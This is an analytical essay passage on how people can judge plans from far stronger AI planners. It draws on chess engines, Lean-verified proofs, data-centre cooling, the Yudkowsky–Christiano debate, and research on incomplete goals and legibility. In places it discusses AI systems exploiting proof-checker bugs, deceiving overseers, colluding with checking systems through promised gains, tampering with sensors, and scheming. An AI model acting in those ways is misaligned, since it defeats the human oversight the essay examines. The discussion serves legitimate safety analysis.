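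Stockfish is a chess program that has long been stronger than any human player. It looks ahead through many lines of play and scores the positions it reaches. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, experts originally wrote the scoring formula by hand from chess concepts and tuned it with test games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the twelve main terms in version 8, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The formula is close to an additive value model, and a club player would recognise nearly every term in it.

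In 2020 the developers added a neural network that scores a position from basic inputs, such as where the pieces stand, without a programmed definition of king safety. They trained it on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches.

The table converts the gain in strength, measured on the Elo rating scale, into expected points from 100 games. A draw counts as half a point.

| Comparison | Elo advantage | Expected points for the stronger side |
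|---|---|---|
| Network against formula, when introduced | Over 80 | At least 61 |
| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | About 130 | 68 |
| Later networks against formula | About 250 | 81 |

The first figure comes from 60,000 very fast games. The second comes from *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, and part of that gain came from retuning the rest of the program, according to Stockfish's release notes. The third comes from the program's documentation, as quoted in the Lichess forum post *SF wiki exploration*. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023.

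The old formula, combined with a deep search, already beat every human, which is good evidence that a few understandable terms can be enough. But the network's advantage shows that the twelve terms missed a good deal, even after years of tuning. The developers didn't need to know what the terms had missed, because they could play thousands of games and count the points.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

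AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network estimates who will win and suggests moves, and a search then explores them. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside the network.

The network processes a position in 20 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers. The researchers took positions from human games and calculated the values of well over a hundred concepts for each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and the most complex was Stockfish 8's total score. For each concept, they fitted a regression to predict its value from a small share of one layer's numbers, then tested the regression on new positions.

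From the tenth layer on, the regression explained more than 75 percent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. So a program with no human teacher had developed something close to the human-written evaluation. The unexplained variation could still matter a great deal in play, since the best few moves often have nearly equal scores.

This result shows only that Stockfish's evaluation can be worked out from what AlphaZero's network computes. The network may also compute many other things and rely on those. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran a regression in the other direction, predicting AlphaZero's estimate from piece counts and Stockfish's terms. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

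Other concepts were harder to find. Several that involve pawns were recovered poorly, and a few could not be recovered at all. The method may be part of the reason, since it penalised regressions that used many of the network's numbers and so would miss a concept spread thinly across a layer. The method also detects only correlations, so it can't establish that AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move.

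Some of the unexplained part had a simple explanation. The researchers looked at the positions where the regression's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the position, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate more of them itself. A principal could likewise ask a planner about the cases where the planner's judgment departs most from a familiar rule.

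Using human games had a drawback, because AlphaZero's most unusual ideas may seldom come up in them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features in AlphaZero's that were absent from human play. The researchers extracted some new concepts from the network and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters, using example positions because they had no words for the concepts. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions.

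So people can learn some of a stronger system's concepts. But the learners were four of the best players alive, and a health authority has no comparable expertise in the plans it has to approve. The researchers also say they found only a subset of the possible concepts.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematicians have a more exact way to accept work they can't follow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

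On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function closely connected to the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Twelve days later Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

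| Proof | Lines of Lean | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | About 17 million | 175,187 |
| Riemann hypothesis, "readable" version | About 300,000 | – |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | About 76,000 | 794 |
| Invariant subspace problem | 3,753 | 16 |

The figures for the three Riemann versions come from Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the last row comes from Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted the two shorter Riemann versions, also written with Claude, five days after the first. The compact one proves the same theorems as the first in less than half a percent of the lines. The length of a planner's first explanation may therefore be a poor measure of how complicated the matter is. The version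 meant for people is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest account isn't necessarily the easiest to follow.

Both results also have versions in ordinary mathematical prose. The invariant subspace paper is five pages long, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published a step-by-step explanation of it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein had a 265-page working draft two days after the release. It reduces the proof to thirteen statements, which it leaves unproved, relying on the Lean code for them.

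Mathematicians didn't wait for a complete explanation. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is identical to that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

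Only the first requires anyone to understand the Riemann hypothesis, and none requires understanding the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent programs checked the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Without a mechanical check, a claimed proof can remain in doubt for years. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts two earlier human attempts on the invariant subspace problem. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but someone found a gap within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo posted another argument for the same answer in 2023, and more than three years later other mathematicians had not validated it. Claude's result means Enflo's conclusion is wrong.

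The checking programs can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike of bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. Relying on these checks means trusting a few small programs that many people have examined, which is much easier than trusting the system that wrote 17 million lines.

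### Stating the goal in advance

Readers can ignore everything about a proof except its correctness only if somebody has already stated the theorem completely. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis the year before the proof, and experts had already vetted the one in Lean's mathematical library. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, places the whole claim in two files and only drivers in the other 175,185.

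A statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a planner can satisfy it. For example, mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no for Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. If the Lean statement had used Banach spaces, the computer would have accepted a proof of an old result. Go Check Yourself therefore confirmed that the definitions describe Hilbert spaces.

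Some releases prove less than their headlines suggest. Xena counts 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that its main result had been checked.

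Complete statements can also be very long. Another company, Axiom, used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state it take up about 5,600 lines. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and thought the proof by Axiom's system was the best evidence that the statement was right.

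Even in mathematics, some people want more than correctness. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have given them no insight. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports similar complaints. The hypothesis is still proved, but someone who values understanding is judging proofs by a second attribute, which no checking program measures.

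### Cooling a data centre

Automated systems that run physical equipment are a closer match for a principal's problem, because they have side effects. In 2016 Google and DeepMind reported that following an AI system's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 percent. By 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and chose the one with the lowest predicted use that stayed within a set of safety limits.

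The operators judged the system mainly by energy use and by whether conditions stayed within the limits they had set. In the 2016 trial, the engineers could see energy use fall when they turned the recommendations on and rise when they turned them off. Under direct control, a separate local system checked each action against the operators' limits, and the operators could take over at any time. They also restricted the AI system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. This was one tradeoff they could understand, while the system handled thousands of sensor readings. Google reported average savings of about 30 percent.

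These measures worked because engineers already knew most of what can go wrong in a cooling plant and had written limits to prevent it. Those limits don't cover everything a neighbour might care about. Evaporating more water can reduce the electricity needed for cooling, so a system that minimises energy could use more water unless somebody measures or limits it.

Chip design has a similar gap between the goal and the measures. In 2021 Google researchers described in Nature an AI system that arranged the large components of a chip in under six hours. It was trained to minimize a weighted sum of wire length, congestion and density, and the researchers then compared the timing, power and area of its layouts with those of layouts by human engineers. Engineers understand all of these measures, but other researchers later disputed whether the system beat existing software, and much of the argument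 was about whether the comparisons were fair.

Plans for a society are harder to test than games or proofs. A lost test game uses a few seconds of computer time, and a failed proof harms nobody. A plan to reorganise a country's hospitals affects millions of people, and nobody can run it 60,000 times and count the successes. Nobody has a complete statement of what the plan should achieve, either. The business students who listed their objectives for choosing an MBA programme missed about half of them, and each was planning for only one person. A government could still copy the data centre's operators by setting limits, measuring a few results and keeping the power to stop, but these precautions would mostly catch the harms that somebody had thought to measure.

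## Whether the claim extends to plans from much stronger planners

The limits on Google's cooling system worked because engineers already knew how a cooling plant can fail. A much stronger planner could propose plans with side effects that nobody has seen. Nearly all the evidence that decisions reduce to a few tradeoffs comes from choices among options that people proposed. Denver's bullets and the nuclear waste sites, for example, differed mainly in ways that specialists knew how to measure.

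People usually devise options by changing the things they already think about and leaving everything else alone. So a short list of attributes may mean that the principal cares about only a few things, or that the principal cares about many things but only a few of them varied among the options. In the second case, a planner that can vary many more things will produce harder decisions.

### Effects that people can name

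The main reason to expect the claim to extend to much stronger planners is that the person approving the plan still cares about the same things, such as health, money and freedom, even though the planner knows more of the factors that drive outcomes. This is why Alice, the chief executive in *What Success Might Look Like*, can run a company whose research she can't understand.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022, revised 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a superintelligent AI's plans to an air conditioner design shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct, they couldn't tell why cold air would come out, because the machine depends on physics they don't know.

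Those people could still have decided whether they wanted a cold room, but they would also have needed to hear about the refrigerant. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A medieval buyer had no word for ozone, but an honest planner that knew the chemistry could have said that more people would get skin cancer or go blind. Here the ozone layer is a driver and health is the attribute. Many effects that sound impossible to explain may likewise be harms people already understand, even if the mechanism is strange to them.

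Other effects are harder to put into familiar terms. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly because of portable cameras and intrusive newspapers. People had long valued being left alone, but they had little reason to list it as an attribute when few options threatened it. A much stronger planner could produce many plans that affect things nobody has yet needed to name. The business students who forgot half their objectives recognised them on a master list, but researchers could write that list only because the decision was familiar.

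Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the gap between AI's knowledge and ours will open so early. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he writes that AI systems might understand roughly the same things as people, only slightly better, or might understand less and make up for it with speed and low cost. They might also do science in a way that human scientists would recognise. If so, the first very powerful planners would mostly return human-scale options, but far more of them. This applies only to early systems, since he also expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" eventually.

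### Menus of similar plans

A choice between plans depends only on how they differ, so effects that every plan shares can be ignored, as they were in the even swaps between waste sites. Two versions of a new kind of power station might each have ten thousand effects but differ only in cost, location and opening date, and a principal could then choose between them as easily as between two hospitals.

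But the principal also has to decide whether to build either one. All ten thousand effects count again when the alternative is building nothing. For an unfamiliar technology, this is probably the more important choice, and adding a third version does not make it easier.

A principal could also tell the planner to offer only plans that differ in a few respects. The planner can always do this, but the result may hide most of the decision. A plan with 20 yes-or-no choices has 1,048,576 possible versions. If the planner offers a menu that varies only three of those choices, which might be the least important ones, the principal sees eight versions and the planner has settled the other 17 choices alone.

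Seven such menus, one after another, would cover all 20 choices. The principal would see at most 56 versions and could understand each comparison. This works well if the choices are independent. If two changes are good only in combination and appear on different menus, the principal may reject both and never learn that they work well together. The planner could put such changes on the same menu if it knows enough about the principal's values to see that they belong together.

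### Checking a plan before carrying it out

Yudkowsky's main argument concerns a *pivotal act*, a step large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People can't perform such an act today, so the AI would have to find a plan that depends on facts they don't know.
2. The plan would have its effects in the real world, which people understand only partly.
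3. People therefore couldn't use their own knowledge to work out all the plan's results.
4. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans at that kind of task.

Yudkowsky concludes that no plan could be powerful enough to save the world and also be one that people could check for safety beforehand.

The argument sets a high standard for checking, since it requires people to foresee all the effects of a plan from an AI that may be trying to fool them. A principal with an honest planner would need to foresee much less, because the planner could report the effects on each attribute. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody can tell from an AI's behaviour whether it is honest, since a capable enough system could choose its behaviour to deceive.

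Christiano calls the claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano writes that verifying work is much easier than generating it in virtually every field of practical research and development. Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. People are more likely to be able to check a series of modest steps than one enormous plan.

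Engineers' experience only partly supports Christiano. They usually verify a design by building it and seeing what happens, which nobody can safely do with a plan whose failure would be irreversible. Checking a plan can also be much easier than devising it and still take too long. If human experts would need 10,000 years to devise a plan and a hundredth of that time to check it, the check would still take a century.

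Checking formal proofs is quick and reliable because somebody has stated exactly what counts as success. In fields without such a standard, errors can survive for a long time. A psychologist can read a paper in an afternoon, but many well-known findings went unchallenged for years before other researchers tried to repeat them and failed.

In a footnote, Christiano accepts some of the same dangers. An AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts so unfamiliar that nobody would recognise the tampering even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. Some bad actions might also have no consequences people could understand until many years later, when the world might be too complicated for them to judge. So the two disagree more about how much useful work AI could do before checking fails than about whether it could eventually fail.

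Other AI systems could help with the checking. Christiano suggests training systems to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals, so that a principal could judge an argument instead of a whole plan. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate with each other against people. For example, a system that designs a dangerous machine could promise a share of the gains to the system checking the design. Christiano thinks early systems will be too messy to make such deals by reasoning about each other's code.

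### What happens to the attributes left out

A planner doesn't have to be deceptive to harm something the principal left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this for a planner that faithfully pursues an incomplete goal. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The principal cares about a certain number of attributes, and more of any of them is always better.
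- The attributes draw on shared resources, so there is a limit to how much of everything the world can have at once.
- The planner's goal includes only some of the attributes, and more of each of those always counts as progress.
- The planner keeps improving the world by that goal until it gets as close as possible to the best achievable score, or the score grows without limit.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final.

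That need not be bad for the principal, because the gains might be worth more than the losses. The main theorem gives conditions under which they aren't. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of achievable states of the world at least that good be *compact*, which here means roughly that states too far out in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, a planner pursuing any incomplete goal eventually drives true value down to any given level.

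The condition usually holds when each further gain on an attribute is worth less than the last or requires a larger sacrifice. It fails if a planner can always trade a unit of one attribute for a unit of another that is worth twice as much, because the trade then never stops being worthwhile.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest of all. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit of each of these and 7 of each of the others:

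| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the system's goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers do well at first, as the goal and the true value rise together. Anyone who watched the site only until its best point would probably want the system to continue, but by the end the site is worse than it was at the start.

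The loss stops at 14.1 because the scores are squared, so a negative score also uses up resources. In the theorem, lowering an attribute always frees some resources, so the decline continues until the attribute reaches its minimum. For an attribute such as the number of people alive, that minimum is zero, the worst possible value.

This is much more worrying than the earlier calculation with a million plans. That calculation assumed that a short score stays closely related to true value even among the most extreme plans, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, higher scores among those plans go with lower true value.

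The theorem also assumes that the principal sets a goal once and then leaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to this arrangement help.

One option is to forbid the planner from changing anything outside its goal. Any gain measured by the goal is then a real gain. In the example, however, this rule would prevent any improvement. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the other two. The researchers also acknowledge that it would be hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

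Another approach is to let the principal change the goal at regular intervals. If the planner might sacrifice a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch the planner off immediately. The results are better if the planner is *efficient*, meaning it gives up no more of the omitted attributes than its gains require. In that case, the principal should name the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra value from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it needs.

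In the example, an attribute with score s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers named the right two attributes, and small steps toward their goal are certain to increase true value. At the best point all four sensitivities are 0.1. Further steps are no longer certain to help, and the designers should stop the system. They have to notice this in time, so the planner must not change the world faster than people can react. It also must not interfere with their ability to change its goal.

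Combining the two remedies gives the most encouraging result. At each step, the principal names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the planner holds all the others fixed. If returns diminish smoothly, repeating this leads to the best possible outcome. The website's designers could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, which would raise true value from 16 to 18. Doing the same with well-being and engagement would then raise it to 20.

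So a principal could, in theory, reach the best outcome without considering more than two attributes at once. But to choose each pair, somebody has to know the sensitivity of every attribute. An attribute that nobody listed would never come up, and the planner would have no instruction to protect it.

### The cost of accepting only human-scale plans

A principal could avoid some of these problems by rejecting every plan that isn't human-scale. The planner would then look for the best plan whose main effects people can describe in familiar terms. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how much better the rejected plans are.

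Nobody seems to have tested whether the claim extends to much stronger planners' plans for a whole society. In chess, Stockfish could beat every human when it evaluated positions with a formula built from named concepts, but it became much stronger when a neural network replaced the formula. A planner restricted to a few understandable tradeoffs could likewise be very useful and still lose badly to an unrestricted one.

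Experiments with language models have measured a related loss, the drop in accuracy when a model has to write answers that a weaker reader can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school maths problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the *prover*, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the *verifier*, judged whether they were correct. The verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

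In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, sometimes with correct solutions and sometimes with deliberately wrong ones. They added the wrong solutions to the next verifier's training data, which made the verifier harder to fool, so the prover had to find new ways to mislead it.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before the training. The prover trained to be checkable stayed easy to judge but achieved only half the improvement in accuracy. The researchers call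 this lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must be readable, because they made one model solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable justification.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested this with smaller models and similar problems:

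| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax. It gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8 percent of the time, and its explanations generally became shorter and better organised during training. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the explanations easier to check. They note that the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

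These results are encouraging about explanations, but a principal who accepts only human-scale plans gives up some quality in the plans themselves. The translator changes only how the model explains its answer. That is enough if a plan has a few important effects and a complicated mechanism. If the plan has thousands of different effects that people care about, a faithful translation will still have to describe thousands of effects. The principal would have to ask for a different plan, and Kim and Lee's experiment can't show how much worse that plan would be.

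The training also relied on problems with known answers, and nobody knows the correct way to reorganise a country's hospitals. The gap in computing power between the prover and the verifier may matter too. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. They couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too limited for the training to work.

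The restriction is also harder to keep when others don't accept it. A health authority can turn down a brilliant plan it can't understand, build an ordinary hospital instead, and lose relatively little. But a company or army that turns down such plans while its rivals accept them could lose everything it was trying to protect.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

Some researchers expect this pressure to make people stop checking AI's work in many areas. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that continuing to check it will become increasingly uncompetitive and eventually infeasible. It therefore considers how people could let AI systems do nearly all the work of building safer successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions.

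The post recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires, which probably means no more capable than top human experts. Weaker systems are easier for people to oversee and less likely to be secretly working against them. Such systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. The post estimates that, with a good start, they would have perhaps a 90 percent chance or better of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over rivals. This estimate largely excludes the danger that the first systems are deceptive, and the post calls deferring in a rush hugely risky.

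People would keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. This resembles the distinction between drivers and attributes, with AI handling the drivers. But strategic decisions also determine which long-term options remain. If an AI system decides how fast to develop its successors, people may later choose freely, but only among the futures still possible after that decision.

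Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, would rather limit stronger planners than defer to them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI development. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top experts, and would not build superintelligence until around 2040. If researchers still didn't know how to make it safe, the pause could continue indefinitely. One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that at full speed, AI systems' work would become too complex for people to understand.

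Even with these limits, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent a year in the early 2030s. If that is even roughly right, people could refuse the strongest planners and still become much richer. But growth that fast would bring changes that are hard to predict, and Kokotajlo's team gives something like this plan only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes almost the opposite view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger wants AI systems to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they think carefully about moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. Before that happens, the blogger wants people to have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming and to see them do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

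Reducing a decision to a simple tradeoff may not be enough, because people might understand the tradeoff perfectly and still choose badly. One of the essay's examples is whether a future with a vast number of modestly happy people is better than one with fewer, much happier people. On one philosophical view, only total well-being matters, while on another, an additional life makes the world better only if it is happy enough. Anyone can understand this choice, yet philosophers who have spent years on it disagree. By the essay's rough estimate, the future that is best on the second view might have only about 1 percent of the value possible on the first.

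Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to answer such questions better than people, and suspects that people left in charge would ignore its answers. Many people would object that they have a right to decide their own future, even if they decide some things badly. The essay proposes a compromise in which humans keep the resources near Earth and AI systems decide what to do with the rest of space. It also suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has become better at philosophy than the best humans. The philosophers would have to judge arguments from a system that might be far better at arguing than they are.
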